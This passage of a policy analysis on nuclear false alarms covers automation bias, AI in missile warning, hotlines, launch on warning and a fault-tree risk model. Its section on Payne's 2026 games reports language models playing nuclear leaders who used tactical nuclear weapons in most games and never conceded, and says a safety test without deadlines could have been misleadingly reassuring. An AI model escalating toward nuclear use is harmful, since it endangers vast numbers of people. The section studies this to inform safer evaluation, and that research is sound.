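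Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Those percentages are of all trials in the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and the comparison group about 18%.

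The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. At that rate, distrust would be a far bigger problem than excessive trust, but the figure is probably inflated. The public sample contributed 1,592 trials, about the number expected if the researchers counted every easier round with AI advice, even when the participant already agreed with the advice. Someone who was right from the start and kept the same answer would then count as rejecting correct advice.

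Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment can't establish this. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, although the statistical model adjusts for this difference. They took the survey in 2025, when AI was more familiar than it had been when the public took it three years earlier.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and a tested system does ordinarily deserve more trust. In the experiment, however, the researchers randomised the accuracy of the advice, so the description gave no information about how accurate it was. The reassuring description alone changed some people's answers, and Petrov's computer had attached a similar reassurance to its report of a launch.

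Participants in the aircraft task gave their own answer before they saw the advice, but a missile warning officer usually sees the machine's alarm first and has no earlier judgement to defend. This could make automation bias stronger in a warning centre. However, the much higher stakes could weaken it, as could the doubt that officers have learned from seeing many false alarms.

The aircraft experiments also couldn't measure errors of omission, which matter for missed attacks. In a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that it failed to flag, and did worse at monitoring than people without one.

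A more reliable machine can make automation bias worse. In a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A warning system that went 20 years without a false alarm would therefore leave its operators poorly prepared for the next one.

### When a human check adds evidence

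A human check is most useful when the person has information that the machine didn't use. Suppose a computer wrongly reports an attack in 1 of every 10 ambiguous events, and an officer looking at separate data would wrongly agree with 1 in 10 of those reports. Together they would confirm a false attack in 1 event in 100. But if the officer accepts 9 in 10 of the computer's reports without looking at anything else, they would confirm a false attack in about 9 events in 100, hardly better than the computer alone.

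NORAD staff who telephoned the radar sites in November 1979 obtained new evidence, because the radar crews could see their own data. A second officer looking at the same computer display adds no new evidence, and neither does a general who hears a summary of what that officer saw. A report that passes through four levels of command may seem to have been confirmed by four people when it still rests on one measurement.

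An officer may also know something that could explain an alarm and that the threat model may not account for, such as that engineers are running a test, that the sun is low behind the target or that the software changed last week. But this knowledge can also mislead. The officers who first attributed the Oregon alarm of October 1979 to falling debris were partly generalising from a similar case a few weeks earlier, and they would have had the same explanation available if the missile had been real.

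A warning centre can protect independent judgement by having one officer assess the sensor data before seeing the computer's conclusion. This takes time, and there may be none to spare in a submarine attack. The centre also needs to preserve the sensor data in a form people can read, and to keep staff who know how to read it.

Realistic practice is harder to arrange in a missile-warning centre than in airport security. Airport security systems occasionally show screeners fake images of weapons, which keeps them alert and measures how many they miss. A missile-warning centre could do the same only by putting simulated attacks on live screens, which is how the alarm of November 1979 began. Its officers can practise on separate equipment, but then they know the attack isn't real.

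### What AI could add to a warning system

The American military already uses AI heavily in conventional war. Its Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command used it extensively in the 2026 war against Iran, and that it got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

Nuclear uses appear to be much more limited. War on the Rocks (2026) interviewed Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had written about AI and nuclear stability two years earlier. They judged that nuclear AI was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, planning and office work, though it had made some progress in protecting nuclear command systems from cyberattack. But military leaders expect to use it more widely. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued in 2024 that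 AI would improve decision-making but must never make nuclear decisions. Governments publish little about the software that processes missile-warning data, so outsiders can't tell how much machine learning it already contains.

AI could in principle reduce both false alarms and misses. A simple system might raise an alarm when a heat source exceeds a certain brightness, so its designers must choose between missing faint missiles and reacting to bright clouds. A machine-learning system could also use the source's flicker, movement and infrared colours, and the position of the sun. Each feature may be weak evidence by itself, but together they could separate missiles from harmless events more clearly, as a better sensor would. Software that used the sun's position might well have identified the reflections of September 1983.

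Faster analysis could also give people more time to question an alarm. If a computer cut the time needed to compare satellite and radar data from three minutes to one, leaders could use the two minutes saved to question the result, but only if their procedures didn't require them to decide sooner.

The main difficulty in training an AI system to recognise a nuclear missile attack is that no one has any examples of one. NORAD's duty officers conferred about nearly 19,000 events between 1977 and 1983, none of which was an attack, so a program that always reported "no attack" would have been right every time. Such a program would be useless, but measuring its accuracy on historical data could not reveal this.

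Developers therefore have to train the system to recognize an attack using missile tests and simulations. Missile tests are a poor guide to a mass attack. Simulations can show one, but only as the programmers imagine it. If they assume that an attack begins with hundreds of missiles, the system may learn to dismiss warnings of a small one, as Petrov did. More simulated data won't correct this assumption, because the new data will reflect it too.

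Real attacks are also too rare to test a system thoroughly. To show with 95% confidence that it detects at least 99% of attacks, it would have to detect about 300 in a row. Engineers could simulate the attacks, but the results would show only that the system detects simulated ones.

A system trained on thousands of common harmless events, such as routine rocket tests and passes by familiar satellites, should become very good at rejecting them. Unusual harmless events, such as the moonrise over Greenland, are much harder to learn. Machine-learning systems often give a confident answer even when an input is unlike anything in their training data, so a system with no category for the moon might have labelled it a missile.

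Exercises create another risk because the label that normally marks their records as simulated can disappear when someone copies, converts or summarises a file. A system trained on simulated attacks would be especially vulnerable to a leak of exercise data like the one in November 1979, because the data would closely resemble what it had learned to classify as an attack.

Engineers could attach a tamper-resistant label to every simulated record and have the live system reject anything that carries it. This would stop many accidents, but an enemy who forged the label could hide a real attack, so a separate physical network for exercises is safer, though more expensive.

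An AI analysis of satellite data also doesn't count as another sensor, because it relies on the same data. If the satellite detects sunlight and the AI misclassifies it as a rocket, the satellite report and the AI's assessment are one piece of evidence. Similarly, several AI systems trained on the same simulations may agree because their training has the same gap. In the voting example, their agreement would fall largely within the shared 2%.

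The way an AI presents its conclusion also matters. Raw detections prompt an officer to ask which satellite made them, but a fluent paragraph stating with 97% confidence that an attack is under way is harder to question, particularly if nobody on duty can find out how the system reached that figure. A useful design would show which sensors support the conclusion, which should have detected something but haven't, and what harmless causes could explain the signals.

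### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, could also advise people on how to respond to a warning. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied how three models behaved when playing the leaders of nuclear-armed states: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself.

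The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither model saw the other's choice until both had decided.

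At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). Tactical weapons are meant for military targets in the disputed region. In 76% of the games, the models threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the opponent's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it once. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose less extreme actions, but a rule of the game escalated them to all-out war. The rule gave nuclear-level actions a 5% to 15% chance of escalating by accident, and the opponent saw the result without knowing it was accidental. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

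GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A safety test that gave the model unlimited time could therefore have been misleadingly reassuring. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

These results don't show how often language models would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis. The game rewarded escalation because the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. In some scenarios, the models read that their opportunity might never come again. No humans played under the same rules, so the 95% figure has no human baseline. People start wars in board games that they would never start in real life, and a model may likewise treat a fictional crisis as a contest to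 win.

The percentages are also imprecise because there were only 21 games, and Payne expected newer models to replace these three soon. More importantly for early warning, the games did not test how a model would assess a doubtful alarm. The accidents were real escalations within the game, whereas a false alarm reports an attack that never happened. The models also did not advise a person who could question or reject their recommendations. Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

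The games do give developers a reason not to assume that a model trained to be helpful and harmless will recommend restraint. A more relevant experiment would give officers ambiguous sensor data, with and without a model's advice, and measure how often they believed false alarms and dismissed real attacks.

### Agreements on human control

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time China had publicly agreed to this with the United States. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022. Scharre and Depp called the statement a valuable first step, but it has no means of enforcement.

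The wider system of nuclear agreements has since weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. That year's conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that AI in nuclear systems may offer better prospects for cooperation than most other nuclear or AI issues, partly because concern about military AI has already produced modest agreements.

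Events since 2024 give this argument some support. In September 2026 Xi met President Donald Trump at the White House. The Chinese account affirmed that AI must remain under human control, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The American account announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Such a channel could help if one country's AI accidentally caused an alarming event, although the other country would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

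Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions". Such an agreement would go well beyond nuclear weapons, but Bessent's statement is one official's description in a television interview. Neither government has explained which decisions the agreement covers or how anyone would check compliance.

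Russia may also be involved. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the three countries discussed human control over nuclear AI around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. It also reports that none of the nuclear-armed states supported a December 2025 UN General Assembly resolution calling for human control of nuclear command systems, because they considered its wording too vague. Pravda.Ru is a weak source for both claims, but the second is consistent with nuclear powers' usual preference for negotiating such rules among themselves.

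The 2024 statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the analysis behind it. A president could comply by personally ordering a launch based on an AI's assessment, even if nobody had checked that assessment against the sensor data. A stronger agreement could require each country to keep a way for people to receive the sensor data separately from the AI. This would be difficult to verify because satellites, which can count missile silos, can't inspect the software in a command bunker.

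## From alarm to action: automatic responses and mutual escalation

A false alarm does little damage until it triggers a response. A fast response leaves little time to discover the mistake, a large one spreads its effects to many places at once, and some responses can't be undone once the mistake is found. SAC's bomber crews started their engines quickly in June 1980 but could switch them off again, whereas a nuclear missile can't be recalled after launch.

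In the known nuclear cases, people decided whether to launch weapons after an alarm, so evidence about automatic responses has to come from elsewhere. Commercial software routinely acts without human approval, and some of the products and rules meant to protect computers and markets have caused large failures.

### Protective software that caused the damage

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee sent customers a routine update to the patterns its software used to recognise malware. A pattern for one virus also matched svchost.exe, a file that Windows needs to run many of its basic services. On computers with a common version of Windows XP, the software removed or disabled the file. The machines lost their network connections, and many restarted repeatedly.

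This was a false alarm followed by an automatic overreaction. The update service spread it by sending the same faulty pattern to every customer within hours. The University of Michigan's hospitals and medical school lost the use of about 8,000 of their 25,000 computers, and a hospital group in Rhode Island postponed some operations. McAfee quickly withdrew the update and issued a corrected one, but many of the damaged machines had no network connection to receive it, so technicians had to restore the file by hand, one computer at a time.

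CrowdStrike's failure on 19 July 2024 looked similar, but it was caused by defective detection instructions rather than a harmless file mistaken for a threat. The company's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows to watch for attacks, so an error in it can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC CrowdStrike released new instructions for detecting a technique that attackers use. The instructions required 21 pieces of input, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, it read from the wrong part of the computer's memory, and Windows crashed.

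CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, an average of more than 100,000 for each minute the file was available. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had crashed. Someone often had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file, and encrypted machines required a recovery key first. Most of the machines were working again within a week or so, but airlines had cancelled thousands of flights.

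Both companies could change huge numbers of computers at once because new attacks spread quickly. CrowdStrike later began releasing this kind of content in stages, so that a faulty file would crash a small group of machines first. The last group to receive an update now waits longer for protection against a real attack, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

Stock exchanges have a different safeguard, the automatic trading halt. On 24 August 2015, after steep falls in Chinese markets, American share prices dropped sharply at the opening. The exchanges paused trading for at least five minutes in any share or fund whose price moved too far too fast. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission counted 1,278 such halts that day in 471 shares and funds.

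Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many shares had opened late or stopped trading, so traders couldn't tell what the baskets were worth, and many stopped bidding. One Vanguard fund fell 32% while the shares it held fell about 9%. When a halt ended, a fund's price could recover fast enough to cause another halt.

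The market really had fallen, so the halts weren't false alarms. Each halt made sense for a single share, but hundreds together removed the prices that traders needed to correct other prices. The halts expired automatically and most prices recovered later that morning, too late for investors whose automatic orders had already sold at the lowest prices. The exchanges later changed how they restart trading after a halt.

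### Launch on warning and the minutes it leaves

Launch on warning is a far more dangerous response. It means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before any warhead has landed. Officials also use the term launch under attack, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined identically during the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive. Barrett, however, says launch under attack requires reports from more independent sensors than launch on warning, and so takes more time.

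The table estimates how much time is left for judgement if a country wants its own missiles safely away before the attack lands.

| Minutes | Missile from Russia | Missile from a submarine near the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Detection and first alert | 4 | 4 |
| From the president's decision until the missiles reach high altitude | 7 | 7 |
| **Left for confirming, conferring, briefing and deciding** | **19** | **4** |

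This rough calculation mixes figures from different countries and decades. The flight times come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) gives only "within minutes of liftoff" for American satellites, so the table uses the Pentagon's upper figure for an alert from China's satellites. The seven-minute figure comes from a 1975 RAND report on Minuteman, the American silo-based missile.

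In those 19 minutes, radar crews have to confirm the track, officers have to confer and reach the president, and the president has to hear the options and choose one. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes of that time. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the system is "not designed to debate the decision". If a submarine fires from close to the coast, four minutes may not be enough even to brief the president.

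Presidents also had little practice. On 6 October 1977 Carter joined a secret telephone conference that simulated a surprise attack. According to the National Security Archive, it was the first such exercise to involve a president, and he may have authorised a simulated retaliation.

### The cases for and against prompt launch

Silos can't move, so an enemy can aim at them in advance. If a president waits for the first explosions, many of the missiles may be destroyed, along with the command posts and radio links needed to fire the rest. An enemy who expects this has a reason to strike first, but has much less to gain if it expects the missiles to be launched before its warheads arrive. Harold Brown argued in 1970 that the possibility of launch on warning would make an attack on the Minuteman fields "relatively risky and unattractive". As Carter's defence secretary, he supported adding launch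 under attack to the war plan.

A country can get some of this deterrence without promising to launch. Under a Reagan directive, the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners very uncertain about what it would do. According to Barrett, some Russian analysts make the same argument for their own country because they fear too few Russian missiles would survive a first strike.

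One argument against launching missiles on warning is that the warning may be wrong. A White House study from around 1960 noted that missiles, unlike bombers, can't be recalled after a false alarm, and expressed doubt that any planned warning system would be reliable enough to justify firing them. The diplomat Paul Nitze called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, believed that 15 minutes' notice was enough to launch much of the force. By one account, he still said that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 Minuteman missiles to ensure that enough survived an attack.

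William Odom also objected on military grounds, arguing in 1979 that American missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty, and that their explosions could destroy any American missiles sent later. He thought the warning systems weren't good enough to establish that American silos were under attack.

 

How much a country gains from launching early depends on what it would lose by waiting. The online reference page *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States* lists 400 warheads on silo missiles out of about 1,670 on strategic launchers, or 24%. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia has 892 of its 1,796 deployed warheads, or 50%, on land-based missiles, though some of those missiles are mobile. The United States would therefore lose a smaller share of its force by waiting, and its submarines at sea could still retaliate. On these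 numbers, the case for prompt launch is weaker for the United States than for Russia.

### American, Russian and Chinese postures

American presidents may launch under attack, but the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that they need not rely on doing so, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*. The silo missiles nevertheless stay on constant alert. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August that the Pentagon planned new guidance emphasising tactical weapons and limited strikes. This guidance would not by itself change how quickly the silo missiles can fire. Congress has made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. The Trump administration reaffirmed this policy in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*.

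Russia's silo and submarine missiles can also launch within minutes. Its 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies. It also allows nuclear use on data showing a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. Such weapons are common in conventional war, so Russian officers have more events to interpret under this clause. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that outsiders can tell whether the military has changed its actual plans. President Putin reportedly needs the defence minister or the chief of the general staff to countersign a launch order, but the second person may not have any new evidence.

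China is moving towards the same capability. *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) summarises the Pentagon's account of an "early warning counterstrike". Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, and large radars can probably confirm the attack. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of its new silos, although Korda's team had not found enough evidence in satellite images to corroborate this.

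Gebara (2026), a US Air Force general, told Congress that this shift would give Chinese leaders new options for coercion despite their policy of "no first use". The policy doesn't remove the danger of a false alarm, because a country that retaliates against an imaginary attack has used nuclear weapons first. China's operators have also had less time than the Americans and Russians to learn what causes their sensors to give false alarms.

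### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, for the opposite situation, in which leaders had waited and an attack had killed them. Most of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers and designers. By their accounts, several conditions must hold before it acts:

1. Senior leaders switch the system on, presumably in a crisis.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
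3. The system finds that its communications link to the leadership is dead.
4. Launch authority passes to officers in a protected bunker, who can then send up rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

People therefore reportedly act at the beginning and the end of the process. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) calls Perimeter semiautonomous for this reason. Barrett describes it as an automated system that permits a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. The descriptions are compatible if the bunker officers make the final decision, but nobody outside Russia can verify that they still do. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

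Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made hasty launches less likely. A leader facing an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and he died. The argument is good in principle, since Perimeter removes one reason to act on weak evidence. But Perimeter can't protect missiles in their silos, and Moscow kept its ability to launch on warning after building it. There is no public evidence that any leader waited longer because of Perimeter.

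Its conditions are also less independent than they seem, because a single nuclear explosion in Moscow, whether from an accident or a terrorist's bomb, could both trigger the sensors and cut the link to the leadership. If the system were already on, the officers in the bunker would have to decide what had happened without anyone to consult.

The United States also had rockets for broadcasting launch orders, but used them only for communication. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green list such rockets and rapid retargeting among the functions already automated in nuclear command in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested that the United States might need an AI-based response system, because faster and stealthier weapons were shortening the time to react.

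### Automation as a threat

A government might also automate a launch to frighten an opponent. A threat of nuclear war against a nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A machine would launch anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz compare handing it the decision to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

Three survey experiments in Britain tested the idea. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Putin first warned NATO vaguely not to use missiles or strike aircraft. They then read one of two versions of what followed. In one, Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear strike and kept the decision himself. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected the forbidden action. The members of parliament who took part read both versions. The table compares the automated threat with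 the explicit threat under human control.

| Participants | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Opposition to defying the threat | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Higher | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, 2024 | No clear difference | Higher | No clear difference |

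In the first experiment, 20% of participants strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the human one. The experiment's wording stressed that a computer "rather than Putin" would decide, and the later experiments dropped this emphasis. Among the members of parliament, automation cut support for defying Russia by about 9 percentage points, even though they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% for both threats. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about a machine, or found it easier to justify backing down to one.

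Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first experiment, 35% of participants thought nuclear use was likely after the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Explicit threats also increased the public's support for military spending, so they could disadvantage Russia later.

Participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have trouble proving this, because it could keep a hidden off switch. The experiments also measured opinions about an imagined crisis rather than decisions in a real one. Still, they identify a worrying incentive. An automated threat is persuasive because nobody can stop it, which also means nobody could stop it after a false alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems.

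### When one side's precaution is the other's warning

A response that is harmless in itself can still set off the other side's alarm. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), Paul Bracken argued that the American and Soviet warning systems had in effect become one system, because each monitored the other side's forces and reacted to what it detected. Dispersing bombers or sending submarines to sea protects them from attack, but a country planning to attack would do the same. Bruce Blair later warned that this interaction was especially dangerous when both sides were prepared to launch quickly.

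The National Security Archive reports that American planners looked for dispersal and heightened alert of Soviet forces as advance signs of an attack, and that senior commanders wanted the option of striking first if they saw them. Soviet precautions against an American attack could therefore have given those commanders a reason to launch one.

A simple calculation shows when such reactions die out. Suppose one side raises an alert of size 1, and each side answers the other's latest alert with an alert of its own. The size of each answer is a fixed multiple of the size of the alert before it, and this multiple is called the gain.

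| Responses so far | Gain of 0.8 | Gain of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6.19 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 38.34 |

With a gain of 0.8, the alerts fade, and their total is 1 / (1 − 0.8), or five times the original. With a gain of 1.2, they keep growing until someone changes how the sides respond or a war begins. If one side responds at 1.5 times the other's alert level and the other responds at half, each full exchange multiplies the alert by 0.75, so one government's restraint can offset the other's overreaction.

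Nobody can measure the size of an alert precisely, and the gain, meaning the size of a response relative to the alert that prompted it, probably rises with tension. But states have sometimes shown restraint. When the United States raised its nuclear alert during the Middle East war of October 1973, Soviet leaders chose not to raise their own. During Able Archer 83, an American officer advised against matching unusual Soviet activity.

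Conventional fighting can make escalation more likely by damaging warning sensors. Barrett cites the political scientist Barry Posen's argument that attacks on a country's warning or command systems may persuade its leaders to use their nuclear weapons before they lose them. Russia's 2024 doctrine lists attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response as grounds for nuclear use. Ukrainian drones had damaged a Russian early-warning radar that May without provoking nuclear use, so such attacks are far from certain to trigger it.

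### Flash war

The gain determines whether an alert grows, but people have less time to notice the growth when each response is faster. With a gain of 1.2, each response is 1.2 times as large as the one before, so ten responses enlarge an alert about sixfold. That takes ten days if each response takes a day, and at most ten minutes if software responds within a minute. Paul Scharre and others call such rapid escalation a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped cut the value of American shares by about a trillion dollars in minutes.

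Share prices recovered that day, and exchanges can halt trading or cancel some trades, but no authority can pause two armies or cancel a missile strike. A pause that affected only some of the forces could also cause trouble, as the halts of August 2015 did when they stopped trading in some securities but not others.

The argument is strongest for cyber operations, air defence and drones, where software may have to act within seconds. It is weaker for nuclear launch, because the known procedures still require human orders. But automated clashes could bring leaders to a decision about nuclear launch sooner, with less idea of how the fighting began.

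### Hotlines, notifications and lower alert levels

The hotline between Washington and Moscow, created in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, lets each government ask the other what is happening. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (1977) estimated that a short urgent message could reach Moscow within five minutes of presidential approval. Translating an incoming message had typically taken about ten minutes. Sending and translating both a question and its answer could therefore take 30 minutes, as long as a missile's flight.

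A protocol signed in September 1976 shortened this by replacing the first message with a code word and a number, each standing for a text agreed in advance.

| Code | Situation |
|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident on the sender's side may involve a nuclear detonation |
| ATOM 222 | The sender's missile-warning system has detected unidentified objects |
| ATOM 333 | Something is interfering with the sender's warning system or its communications |
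| ATOM 444 | The sender's non-nuclear missile has gone astray and may cross the border |
| ATOM 555 | The sender has detected an unexplained nuclear incident and wants clarification |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident has occurred and the other side might misread the sender's actions |

A government that received code 222, 333 or 555 had to urgently send any relevant information it had. The codes cover several causes of past false alarms, including stray objects and radar interference, but couldn't prove that the sender was honest. The protocol took effect in March 1977 and may have remained entirely secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive.

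Advance notice of launches prevents some alarms. Under the 1988 *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, Washington and Moscow tell each other about launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least a day ahead. The agreement did not cover Norway's 1995 launch of a research rocket. Russia and China have a similar arrangement, but the Federation of American Scientists notes that the United States and China do not, and the Pentagon reports that Beijing has shown no interest in one.

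The two governments also opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange routine notifications and can carry urgent ones. When American forces went on high alert after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American centre told its Russian counterpart that the alert was not directed at Russia, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*. The message was meant to keep a precaution from looking like a threat. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, consider the centres valuable but admit their contribution is hard to measure. Hayes (2026), in *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, proposes that nuclear states also share their procedures for handling warning errors.

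Lowering alert levels would give leaders more time to decide, which messages can't do. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Three Steps to Avert an Accidental Nuclear War*, Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn urge the United States and Russia to stop keeping missiles ready to fire within minutes. If preparing a missile took hours, an eight-minute false alarm would end before anyone could launch it.

Opponents reply that in a crisis both sides would rush to make their missiles ready again, and each would see the other doing it. The side that finished first might be tempted to strike. This danger is smaller if enough weapons can survive an attack without being ready to fire, as those on submarines at sea can. It is greater for a country that depends on missiles in silos, and such a country also has the strongest reason to refuse to take them off alert.

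## How likely a false alarm is to cause a nuclear war

Whether missiles should come off alert depends partly on how often a false alarm would start a nuclear war if they stay on alert. No false alarm has ever started one, so analysts have estimated how often the steps leading to such a war occur. The most detailed public attempt is the 2013 model by Barrett and colleagues, which covers inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. In such a war, one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires first, believing that it is retaliating.

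### The 2013 fault tree

Safety engineers at nuclear power stations use a diagram called a fault tree. It starts with the disaster at the top and works down through the failures that could cause it, showing which have to happen together and which are enough by themselves.

In the model, a false alarm in calm times causes a nuclear war only if it is serious enough for a Threat Assessment Conference, officers raise it to a Missile Attack Conference, and leaders decide to launch. In a crisis, even an alarm at the lowest level, the Missile Display Conference, can count as serious if officers can't explain it before time runs out. A terrorist's nuclear bomb that resembles a missile attack can start the same sequence in calm times or in a crisis.

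Barrett and colleagues treat false alarms as a Poisson process, in which events occur randomly and independently at a constant average rate. If false alarms would cause wars at an average rate of x a year, the chance of at least one such war in t years is 1 − e^(−xt). They find x by multiplying the rate of each type of alarm by the chance of each later failure, then adding the results.

For example, suppose serious false alarms occur once a year, officers raise 2% of them to the top level, and leaders launch in a third of those cases. The rate of nuclear war would be 1 × 0.02 × 1/3, or about 0.0067 a year. Over 50 years, the chance of war would be 28%.

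In the model, the chance that officers still haven't explained an alarm by the deadline is e^(−w/y), where w is the number of minutes they have and y is the average number they need. The central value for y is 3.5 minutes. With that value, if Russian leaders in a crisis seem to face land-based missiles, they have about 16 minutes, and about 1% of alarms would remain unexplained. If the missiles seem to come from a nearby submarine, the leaders have at most one minute, and at least 75% of alarms would remain unexplained.

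Most of the inputs are uncertain, so Barrett and colleagues gave each one a range and ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. They also tested two assumptions about when leaders might believe a false alarm.

| Estimated chance of inadvertent war each year | False alarms dangerous at any time | False alarms dangerous only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
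| Range containing 90% of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of runs gave very high results. The ranges are very wide. If the annual chance stayed constant for 50 years, the first column's range would imply a 1% to 97% chance of war over that period.

Crises account for about half of the mean risk in the first column, although with the average inputs the two countries would spend less than 14 hours a year in crisis. In the model, a day of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as a day of calm.

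### Inputs that rest on judgement

Barrett and colleagues took their false-alarm rates from NORAD's conference counts for 1977 to 1983 and applied these American figures to both countries from 1975 to 2012. They had little choice, because NORAD stopped releasing the figures in the mid-1980s and no Soviet or Russian counts are public.

The frequency of crises is more of a judgement. The model's most likely value is one every 50 years, which counts only the Cuban missile crisis, and the range is zero to three every 50 years. In the model, each crisis lasts 13 to 30 days.

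The weakest input is the chance that leaders would launch once a false alarm reached them. The researchers first treated every probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then lowered the estimate for each occasion when leaders could have launched but did not. After n such occasions, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). They counted one occasion in calm times, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gives 1 in 3, and none in crises, which gives 1 in 2.

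These figures mostly reflect ignorance. If leaders would launch after only 1 such alarm in 100, the risk in calm times would be about 33 times lower. Oddly, if a historian removed the rocket alarm from the count because they thought it was never serious, the method's estimate of the chance of a launch in calm times would rise from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2.

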